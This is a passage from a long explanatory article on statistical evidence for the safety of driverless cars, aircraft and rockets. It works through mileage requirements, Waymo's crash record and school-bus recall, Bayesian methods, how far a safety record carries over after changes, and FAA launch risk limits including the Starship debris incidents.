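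Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a trend from a handful of repairs continues far beyond the data. Developers of self-driving cars can draw a similar trend from how often safety drivers take over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider that trend useful for planning but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

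Testers could also try running the software faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, and Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a system could take 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, and a car's software also has to process a rapid stream of images.

Matching human drivers is a much easier target than the aircraft requirement. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At 30 miles per hour, that is about one death in 3 million hours of driving, a total that a large fleet can reach.

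### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for RAND, calculated how far. They solved the zero-failure equation for the number of miles, n, where R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the required confidence:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

At the human rate, R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, n is about 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. For 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components and NASA accepts for rockets, 64 million miles would be enough.

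Driving without a death gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes many more miles, because the relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human-driven cars.

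Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car would have to drive to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers. They wanted at most a 5% chance of judging a car safer when it was not, and an 80% chance of recognising one that was 20% safer. The table gives the distances for deaths and for more common events.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
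|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, from a run with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. A car that is 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of being shown to be safer within 580 million miles.

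All these figures are based on a fixed, known human death rate, but the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also covers freeway driving and motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so it is a rough standard for a taxi on city streets.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, called the 400-year figure "just silly". If 100,000 cars each drove at the same speed for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

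Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher and one of Zhao's co-authors, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which has already been decided for a company with 100,000 driverless cars on the road. Strigini compared this to certifying airliners. The FAA can see afterwards that most types have had few accidents, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will be one of the exceptions.

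### Deaths in Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 almost equal RAND's 275 million. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. If no one had died in crashes involving a Waymo, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars. On 19 January 2025 a speeding car hit a driverless Waymo that had stopped at a red light in San Francisco, causing a six-car pile-up in which one person died, according to SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers. On 14 September that year a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove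 off. Waymo says in the *NHTSA SGO crash report* that its car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian. The report gives the car's speed as 8 miles per hour.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Of its three crashes with a serious injury or a death, two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. If these include both known deaths, Waymo has had two or three fatal crashes, unless it is missing a police report for another fatal crash.

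In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's mileage figures end in June and exclude Dallas, so this death does not belong in the calculation.

Each death raises the upper limit. For two deaths, the limit is the expected number μ at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer:

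e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

The solution is about 6.3. Dividing that by 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The table treats each fatal crash as one death.

| Deaths | Upper limit on expected deaths | Upper limit per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
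| 1 | 4.7 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.86 | 711 million |

If we count every death regardless of fault, Waymo's death rate could be more than twice the 2013 human rate or far lower, because two deaths are too few for a precise estimate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

The limit depends heavily on who was at fault. According to published accounts, other drivers caused the San Francisco crash, and the motorcyclist ran into the Waymo in Tempe. If Waymo's cars have caused no deaths, the first row of the table applies and the limit is 1.10. The count of zero relies partly on Waymo's own description of the Tempe crash, and it assumes that Waymo's car did not cause a death in the third serious crash.

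The human death rate must count deaths in the same way as the Waymo figure we compare it with. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, although two drivers were involved and usually only one was to blame. The national rate of 1.09 is therefore closer to a rate of deaths that drivers cause, and it is somewhat high even for that, because some deaths are no driver's fault. If we count every fatal crash that involves a Waymo, we should compare the result with a higher human rate, which would make the two known deaths look less bad for Waymo.

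### Estimating deaths from injuries

Counting injuries gives an answer much sooner than counting deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. Chance could easily turn two deaths into none or five, but it would rarely change Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes by more than about 15%. After only 71 million miles, Waymo had had 34 crashes in which an airbag opened, enough to show a reduction of about 71%.

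To estimate Waymo's death rate from its injury-crash rate, we have to assume that its injury crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. If so, an 82% cut in injury crashes means an 82% cut in deaths, to about 0.2 per 100 million miles. We would then expect about 0.5 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, with about a 10% chance of two or more. The two known deaths are therefore only weak evidence against this estimate, especially as Waymo's cars seem not to have caused them.

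The assumption may not hold, because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. On city streets they usually happen at low speed, which should make deaths rarer. But both known deaths followed a rear-end crash, and driving software can't do much about a speeding car coming from behind.

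Software could also have a fault that causes rare but fatal crashes, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at high speed. Such a fault would hardly change the number of injuries. Serious injuries are a better guide to the risk of death, because the crashes that cause them are more like fatal ones. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is encouraging, though it is based on only three crashes.

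### Ruling out a much worse car

The technology writer Brad Templeton (2017) thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from RAND's figures. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, he accepts that proving a small improvement on human drivers could take a billion miles, but argues that a developer only needs to show that its car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. Teenagers get a licence after a basic test, although they crash more than experienced drivers, and the authorities withdraw it only if their record turns out to be very bad.

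A developer would likewise release its cars after the usual staged tests and watch the crash rate. If the rate rose, it would restrict where the cars could drive or put safety drivers back in them.

Showing that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher than the human rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it is no more than twice the human rate takes about 138 million, and showing that it is no more than ten times the human rate takes 27.5 million.

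It is less certain that the developer would notice a bad car in time. Suppose it promises to withdraw the cars if they cause two deaths in their first 30 million miles. The chance that the developer would have to withdraw them is 84% if they are ten times as deadly as human drivers, 14% if they are twice as deadly, and about 4% if they are as safe as human drivers. A stricter rule would catch more bad cars, but it would also withdraw good ones more often.

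Counting injuries would help, since over 10 million miles human drivers would have about eight reported injuries and cars twice as dangerous would have about 15. Templeton's approach is therefore a reasonable way to catch a car that often hurts people. It is less likely to catch one that drives smoothly but has a rare, deadly fault.

Examiners can give teenagers the benefit of the doubt because millions of earlier teenagers have shown roughly how new drivers turn out. A new driving system has no such history, so its developer has to supply evidence that it deserves the same benefit.

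### Simulating the dangerous moments

Simulation can greatly reduce the driving needed. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every million miles, and the developer wants to show that its car would hit the child in no more than one in 1,000 such cases. On real roads, the car would need 3,000 encounters without a collision, which would take 3 billion miles. A computer could run 3,000 versions of the encounter in a day. Multiplying one encounter per million miles by one collision per 1,000 encounters gives at most one collision of this kind per billion miles.

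Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the researchers could only replay crashes that human drivers had been in, so the study could not reveal deaths that the software might cause in situations a person would handle easily.

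The calculation for the child has a similar limit, since it covers only situations engineers have thought of. It also relies on an estimate of how often those situations happen and on a simulator that accurately copies the sensors and other road users. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times what it had driven on real roads, but its cars still drove into closed freeway sections in 2026. Another billion simulated miles would probably not reveal a hazard that the simulator doesn't contain.

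Waymo's closed-course checks of its simulator work well for braking distances, but they reveal much less about what a crowd of pedestrians will do.

### Starting with a belief about the car

RAND's calculation is based only on a car's mileage. Before the car drives alone, its developer has also studied the design and run many other tests. Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor uses the design studies and earlier tests to judge how probable each possible death rate is, then adjusts those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

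Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible death rate. If they choose a curve for convenience, its shape can largely determine the result, because there are so few deaths in the data to outweigh it. In their main example, Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor only for θ, the probability that the car meets the developer's goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The researchers then use the set of beliefs least favourable to the car among all those consistent with θ. They call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

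If nobody has died, the least favourable case is simple. Either the car just meets its goal g, with probability θ, or it is fractionally worse than the human rate p. After n miles without a death, the odds that it meets the goal are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − g)n)

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no miles. One who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The method requires fewer miles than RAND's figure only if the assessor starts with at least about 50% confidence.

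A death greatly increases the number of miles required. With 90% confidence at the start, the formula gives about 1.6 billion miles after one death and 3 billion after two, compared with 435 million and 578 million under the ordinary calculation.

These huge distances come from an assumption about how safe a car could be. Zhao and colleagues allow death rates as low as one per million billion miles. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the developer's goal is that safe, so one death is very strong evidence that the car does not meet it. If the assessor assumes that no car could be safer than the goal, the distance after one death falls to about 500 million miles. That assumption seems more realistic when the count includes deaths caused by other drivers, since even a perfect car can be hit while waiting at a red light.

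The method's main weakness is the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, have proved free of dangerous faults. They think a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop might justify high confidence, because engineers can verify it by established methods. But there are few comparable systems, and a backup can't stop the car for a pedestrian that neither it nor the main software has detected. Strigini acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

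### Growing the fleet in steps

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini have studied a more modest claim, that the next stage of driving will probably be safe. In the approach they call "bootstrapping confidence", a company starts with a few cars, and each period without an accident gives it grounds to enlarge the fleet.

In a simple version, an assessor is 90% confident that the car will practically never cause a death, but knows nothing about how dangerous it is if that belief is wrong. Before the first mile, the chance of a death in the first stage could be as high as 10%. If the stage passes without a death, the company drives the same distance again.

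The risk in this second stage is at most about 2.6%. It is highest for a car with an even chance of completing each stage safely, because a more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already and a less dangerous one will probably get through the second stage too. One clean stage cuts the probability of having a car with even odds from 10% to 5.3%, and the risk is half of that because the car would have a 50% chance of killing someone in the second stage.

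The same limit applies each time the company doubles its total mileage, so the fleet can grow quickly. But if the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the limit after a clean stage is 17%, which few people would accept.

Koopman objects that it is unsafe to find out whether a car is safe by driving it without a human in it, and that growing the fleet in steps does not solve this. If the car is dangerous, the company may learn so only when somebody dies. That may take a while, because a car ten times as deadly as human drivers has about a one-in-three chance of covering its first 10 million miles without a death. The company would then have grounds to put more of them on the road.

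The mathematics does not resolve this objection, because the low risk in each stage comes mostly from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. A company with strong evidence from its design work and supervised driving can use bootstrapping to limit how fast it grows. Without that evidence, driving only a few driverless miles at first can limit how many people are endangered, but it does not make those miles safe.

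Koopman has also pointed out that the calculation assumes the car and its driving conditions stay the same, which is usually wrong. Strigini still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions will also fail under realistic ones. But the 2.6% limit holds only if the next stage uses the same software on the same kinds of road, and companies usually expand to reach new kinds of road.

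## Whether a safety record still counts after a design change or a move to a new city

Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles come from several cities and many versions of its software, and the company has since introduced a vehicle with different sensors. Under the strict rule that Littlewood recommends for safety-critical software, the safety record would start again from zero with each new version. Aviation regulators and rocket customers use neither this rule nor the opposite approach, which would add every mile a company has ever driven to a single total.

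### Changed aircraft and rockets

An airliner's maker doesn't have to prove the whole aircraft again after every change. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the maker must show that the changed parts and every area they affect meet the rules. The existing evidence still counts for the rest of the aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the maker has to apply for a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate substantially the whole design.

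Similarly, the FAA lets a maker skip flutter flight tests after minor changes to a certified aircraft's shape, mass or stiffness, if analysis or ground tests show that the effect on flutter is negligible.

Small changes can add up, however. The FAA (2000) tightened its rules because makers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly changing old ones. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), these changes had made the products significantly different from the originals. The FAA now considers each change together with earlier relevant ones. If the combined change is significant, the changed areas generally have to meet the latest rules, not those in force when the FAA first approved the type. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

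Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a type that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing examined the enlarged MCAS but misjudged how the change would affect pilots' ability to cope with a failed sensor. The rules for changed aircraft work only if engineers can trace what a change affects.

NASA counts a rocket's flights towards certification only if they used a common configuration, and for Crew Dragon it asked for seven flights of a fixed configuration. An earlier version of its certification table also allowed for extra review after a major upgrade. A new engine may therefore lead to more review even if the rocket has never failed, and a rocket that has failed can keep its certification if NASA accepts the explanation of the cause and the correction. In both cases NASA is asking whether engineers understand how the next rocket will differ from those already flown.

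### Waymo's software releases

Waymo changes its software much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Its recall filings give the dates of some releases for driverless use. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions one from 7 November 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions two more, from 20 August and 5 November 2025. The last of these contained an urgent fix that Waymo sent out ahead of schedule.

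The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo began replacing it about seven weeks later. The company was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, so the release probably covered about 15 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 57 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have had about 10 at their usual rate. The record of a single release can therefore show whether injuries have risen sharply, but it is far too short to measure the death rate, since human drivers would have caused only about 0.16 deaths over the same distance.

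New sensors are a bigger change. The Ojai, a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, uses Waymo's sixth-generation system, which has 13 cameras and four laser scanners, down from 29 and five in the fifth generation. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported in June 2026 that the van had just entered service, so nearly all of the 271 million miles come from older vehicles. Waymo puts specialists back behind the wheel for a new vehicle, but in 2024 it said that experience with earlier generations should let the new system drive without them in about half the usual time.

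Faults also carry over between generations. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The recall that followed covered both generations of the driving system (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall over freeway construction zones left out the sixth generation. But that recall applied only to vehicles able to use freeways without a driver, so the omission isn't evidence that the new system handles construction zones better.

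### The school-bus recall

The August 2025 release also introduced a fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is folded away. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

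Earlier versions of the software had included the feature for clearing the way without causing this problem. An engineer listing the areas affected by a new prediction method might easily have left out school buses. The main difficulty in applying the aircraft rule to driving software is that it is hard to foresee everything a change will affect. This is even harder with neural networks, because retraining one can alter its response to almost anything.

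On 22 September, Waymo recorded the first case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. It found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for passing school buses, though none had hit anyone while passing one. A week later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had fixed the software and whether it would stop driving in Austin while children board and leave buses. The city's school district, which had documented 19 cases, had already asked Waymo to stop driving at those times. Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

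That was too optimistic. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a self-driving car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

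Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. In the January case the car had stopped correctly, so a test of the software alone could have missed the danger. The safety evidence for a driverless taxi service also depends on the remote staff, including their training and what they can see on their screens. If a company changes any of these, it changes part of the system that produced the safety record.

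In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody notices the violation.

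### How much of the old record to credit

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines whether an assessor could give a new version partial credit for the old version's record. It considers a system that has to act on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The assessor states how reliable the old system is and how likely it is that the new one is no worse. The calculation then uses the least favourable case that fits those beliefs, as in the conservative method that Zhao and colleagues applied to cars.

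In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the least favourable case these two doubts never overlap, so they add up to 11%. That leaves an 89% chance that the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 demands. For the other 11%, the worst possibility is that it fails every time. Before any tests, the expected chance of failure on a demand is therefore

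0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

or about one in nine. The old system's excellent record has provided very little reassurance.

Tests help quickly, because a system that always fails would not survive the first one. After n demands without a failure, the most worrying possibility is a system with some intermediate failure rate z, low enough to have survived the tests but high enough to matter. The expected chance of failure on the next demand becomes

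[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999^n + 0.11 × z(1 − z)^n] / [0.89 × 0.999^n + 0.11 × (1 − z)^n]

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. After 10 clean demands, z is about 0.096 and the result is 0.0051. The last column of the table is for an assessor who also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults at all.

| Clean demands on the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | Certain it is no worse | 90% sure, and the old system may be faultless |
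|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

In the two middle columns, the figure never falls below one in 1,000, however long the tests go on, because the new system might be only as good as the old one, and the assessor has not said that the old one might be better than one in 1,000. The last column has no such lower limit.

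Using the old system's record doesn't always reduce the testing needed. In another example, which describes the old system more fully, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000 failure-free demands to support a failure rate of about one in 8,800. The ordinary zero-failure calculation, at 99% confidence, needs only about 40,000. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 demands support a rate of one in 38,000, for which the ordinary calculation would need 175,000.

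Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old system's estimated reliability and updating it with the new test results, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This method is too optimistic, although it looks cautious, because the engineers may have turned a bad system into a mediocre one. A mediocre system is more likely than a bad one to pass the tests, so a run without failures is weaker evidence against it. In their example, the method gives a failure rate of about one in 112,000 after 100,000 demands without a failure, roughly a third of the rate in the least favourable case.

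For a car, the assessor would also have to define "no worse." The August release may well have matched the previous one's overall crash rate, but it was worse at waiting for school buses.

### From City A to City B

The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket used a navigation unit that had worked well on the Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than the Ariane 4, and a number in the software grew too large for its allotted memory. The main and backup units both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

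IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think there are reasonable objections to such a strict rule, since a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They calculated how much evidence a hypothetical car's record in City A might provide about its safety in City B.

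Their assessor is 90% confident that, in each city, the car meets its goal of one death per 10 billion miles. This is 100 times better than the human rate, which they round to one per 100 million. The assessor is also 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in City B as in City A. The table lists the miles, calculated with their formula, that the car must drive in City B without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe there as human drivers.

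| Miles in City A without a death | Miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| City A ignored | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 300 million | 19 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

At first the old miles lower the requirement. It rises again in the last two rows because a car that only just met its goal would have caused about one death in 10 billion miles. A clean record that long suggests that the car is almost perfect in City A, but the assessor has given no reason why such a car could not be dangerous in City B. Real assessors would probably find this result too pessimistic, but to avoid it they would have to explain how safety in one city relates to safety in the other.

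The result also depends heavily on the assessor being 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in City B. If the assessor is only 80% confident, then even with 300 million miles in City A, the car would need about 90 million miles in City B, which is more than if the assessor had ignored City A. A company moving from Phoenix to Dallas might be able to justify 95%, but it would have more trouble doing so for Denver in January.

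### Whether driving has a flight envelope

Aircraft makers can use results at one test speed to predict behaviour at the next because physics connects the two. Engineers have no similar way to calculate how a car will behave in Dallas from its results in Phoenix and Atlanta. Driving software can also change its behaviour abruptly. In one case, a slightly different prediction about a school bus made a car drive on instead of waiting, without any gradual change that engineers could have measured beforehand, as they can measure a loss of damping in an aircraft.

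A fix made after failures in one city may not prevent similar failures in another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Engineers who had listed "freeway construction" as a single condition would have grouped together at least two different problems.

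A defender of staged driving can reply that engineers don't need an equation linking two cities if they can list the conditions in each, simulate them, and sample the streets to find conditions missing from the list. They can also keep the car out of conditions it handles badly. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood.

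Sampling can even provide an estimate of what is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be of a kind nobody has seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose specialists record 50,000 unusual scenes in a new city, and 100 kinds of scene appear only once. The chance that the next unusual scene will be of a new kind is about one in 500. If the specialists continue until they have recorded 500,000 scenes, and only 50 kinds have appeared once, the chance falls to one in 10,000. A company could keep the specialists until this chance falls below a set threshold.

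The estimate depends on how engineers sort the scenes, and it covers only unfamiliar ones. In August 2025 a stopped school bus would have counted as a familiar scene. To catch that fault before release, engineers would have had to run the new software through enough school-bus scenes, with the car waiting in the right position for the right length of time.

Simulation is the practical way to do this for every release, but it needs realistic road users. If engineers replay a recording and the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded driver behind can't react and may run into the car. Simulators therefore include road users that respond. In 2023 Waymo researchers started a public contest for programs that imitate real road users. Each program receives about one second of real traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Its score depends on how well the speeds,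 gaps and collisions in these versions match what happened.

A high score shows that the simulated traffic is realistic on ordinary streets. It is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic in the moments before a crash, because so few of the recordings contain one. A company could test its simulator more rigorously by publishing the crash rate it predicts for a new city, then comparing that with the actual rate after several million miles of driving there.

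Checking whether a safety record has carried over to a new city can take millions of miles. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in Waymo's first 555,000 driverless miles in Austin, which matched the human rate there. But at Waymo's average rate across all the cities studied, there was a 16% chance of two or more crashes, so the result was consistent with the safety record having carried over completely or not at all. Over 5 million miles, about six crashes would be expected at Waymo's average rate and 17 at the human rate in Austin, which would make the two much easier to tell apart.

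By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there was about the same as across all its cities, even though its cars kept passing school buses in Austin. This is good evidence that its safety record in ordinary driving carries over to large American cities with mild winters. Denver will be a harder test because of the snow.

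## Who bears the risk while testing is under way

Waymo can prepare for Denver's snow in simulation and with specialists at the wheel, but its first driverless winter there will still be partly a test, and the pedestrians around the cars will not have agreed to take part. Aircraft makers and rocket companies expose far fewer strangers to risk when they test.

### Test crews

The people most at risk in an aircraft test are the crew, who are trained for the work and can refuse it. Under the FAA's rules for certification flights, the maker must provide for parachutes and emergency escape, and must stop the tests if its own pilot is unwilling to fly them. Other federal rules bar experimental aircraft from carrying paying passengers and generally confine flight tests to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic.

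A crew's consent means less if the engineers have misjudged the danger. The Gulfstream crew at Roswell knew that takeoffs with one engine idling were risky, but they relied on a predicted stall angle that was about 2° too high. Passengers can also bear the risk of an unfinished design after certification. After the first 737 MAX crash, people kept boarding the aircraft while Boeing was correcting its software.

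### The risk limits for a launch

A launch company protects the public mainly by keeping people out of the way. It arranges for ships and aircraft to stay clear of the places where debris is most likely to fall. Large rockets also carry a flight safety system, which ends the flight if the rocket strays too far, usually by blowing up the rocket.

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits the remaining risk to the public. For each launch, the expected number of public casualties, counting deaths and serious injuries, must not exceed 0.0001. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

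The expected number is the average that would result if the company could repeat the same launch many times. For each place where debris might fall, analysts multiply three numbers:

expected casualties = chance that debris falls there × people per square kilometre × area in which the debris would hurt someone

They add up the results for every place, then include the risks from explosions and toxic gas.

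Suppose a rocket has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking up where its debris would scatter over a rural district of 100 square kilometres. The district has 2,000 residents, or 20 per square kilometre, and the pieces would hurt anyone within a total area of 0.01 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is

0.001 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The residents' combined risk is two in 10,000, twice the limit, although each resident's own risk is only one in 10 million. The company could choose a path farther from the district, arrange for half the residents to leave for the day, or show that a breakup there is less likely.

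The requirements also depend on how much harm a failure would cause if it happened. In this example, a breakup would cause 0.2 casualties on average. An average above 0.01 requires a flight safety system that meets the FAA's strictest standard.

That system may not work as planned. On Starship's first flight, in April 2023, the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds after the explosives fired. The FAA closed the mishap investigation that September but listed 63 corrective actions that SpaceX still had to take, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system (FAA, 2023).

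### Starship debris over the Caribbean

The one-in-10,000 limit does not cover people in aircraft. Under a separate limit, the company must keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to one in a million. According to the FAA's *Debris Response Areas*, the agency closes the most dangerous airspace before a launch and can also plan debris response areas outside it. It normally activates these only after a rocket has malfunctioned, when aircraft may already be inside them.

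When a Starship upper stage broke up on 16 January 2025, at least 11 aircraft were in the airspace that the FAA then closed, ProPublica found. They left within 15 minutes, but the FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes, and some aircraft waiting outside ran low on fuel. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed FAA records, reported that three flights carrying about 450 people went through the area. All three landed safely. Iberia, which operated one of them, said the debris had already fallen when its flight passed through.

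The closure created a second danger, because controllers suddenly had to reroute many aircraft. At least two came so close together that a controller had to intervene. Controllers in Miami first learned of the breakup from pilots who could see it. The FAA activated the response areas four minutes after the ship's data began to cut out, and SpaceX took another 15 minutes to confirm that the ship was disintegrating. Debris damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands but injured nobody.

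SpaceX said it had put no aircraft at risk, and the former head of the FAA's commercial space office told ProPublica that the risk was within the agency's limits. Starship has launched 15 times without hitting an aircraft, but by the zero-failure equation this shows only that the chance of hitting one is below about 18% per launch. The claim that it is below one in a million depends almost entirely on models of how debris falls. Several experts told ProPublica that these models are very uncertain, and one said that a 300-gram piece could destroy an aircraft.

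SpaceX launched the next Starship seven weeks later, with the FAA's permission, before the investigation had ended. The company runs such investigations itself, and the FAA reviews the company's corrective actions (Fortune, 2025).

The second ship also broke up. The breakup affected about 240 flights, according to DW, including 28 that diverted and 40 that waited in the air for an average of 22 minutes. SpaceX identified eight corrective actions, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

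The FAA was more cautious before the May 2025 flight. It closed airspace in advance out to 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site and kept the launch out of the busiest hours. The closure was likely to affect at least 175 flights, but when the booster exploded, the FAA had to divert only one aircraft and hold another. These precautions shifted some of the burden on passengers from danger to delay.

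The FAA had also convened a panel to review the risk from debris. It suspended the panel in August, saying that most of the panel's recommendations were already being carried out. The agency still warned airlines the following January, in *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities* (2026), that debris might fall outside the response areas, and advised them to carry enough fuel to wait. *Flying* reported that a booster failure in May 2026 led to another activation, which delayed airline flights.

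### From 25 launches a year to 456

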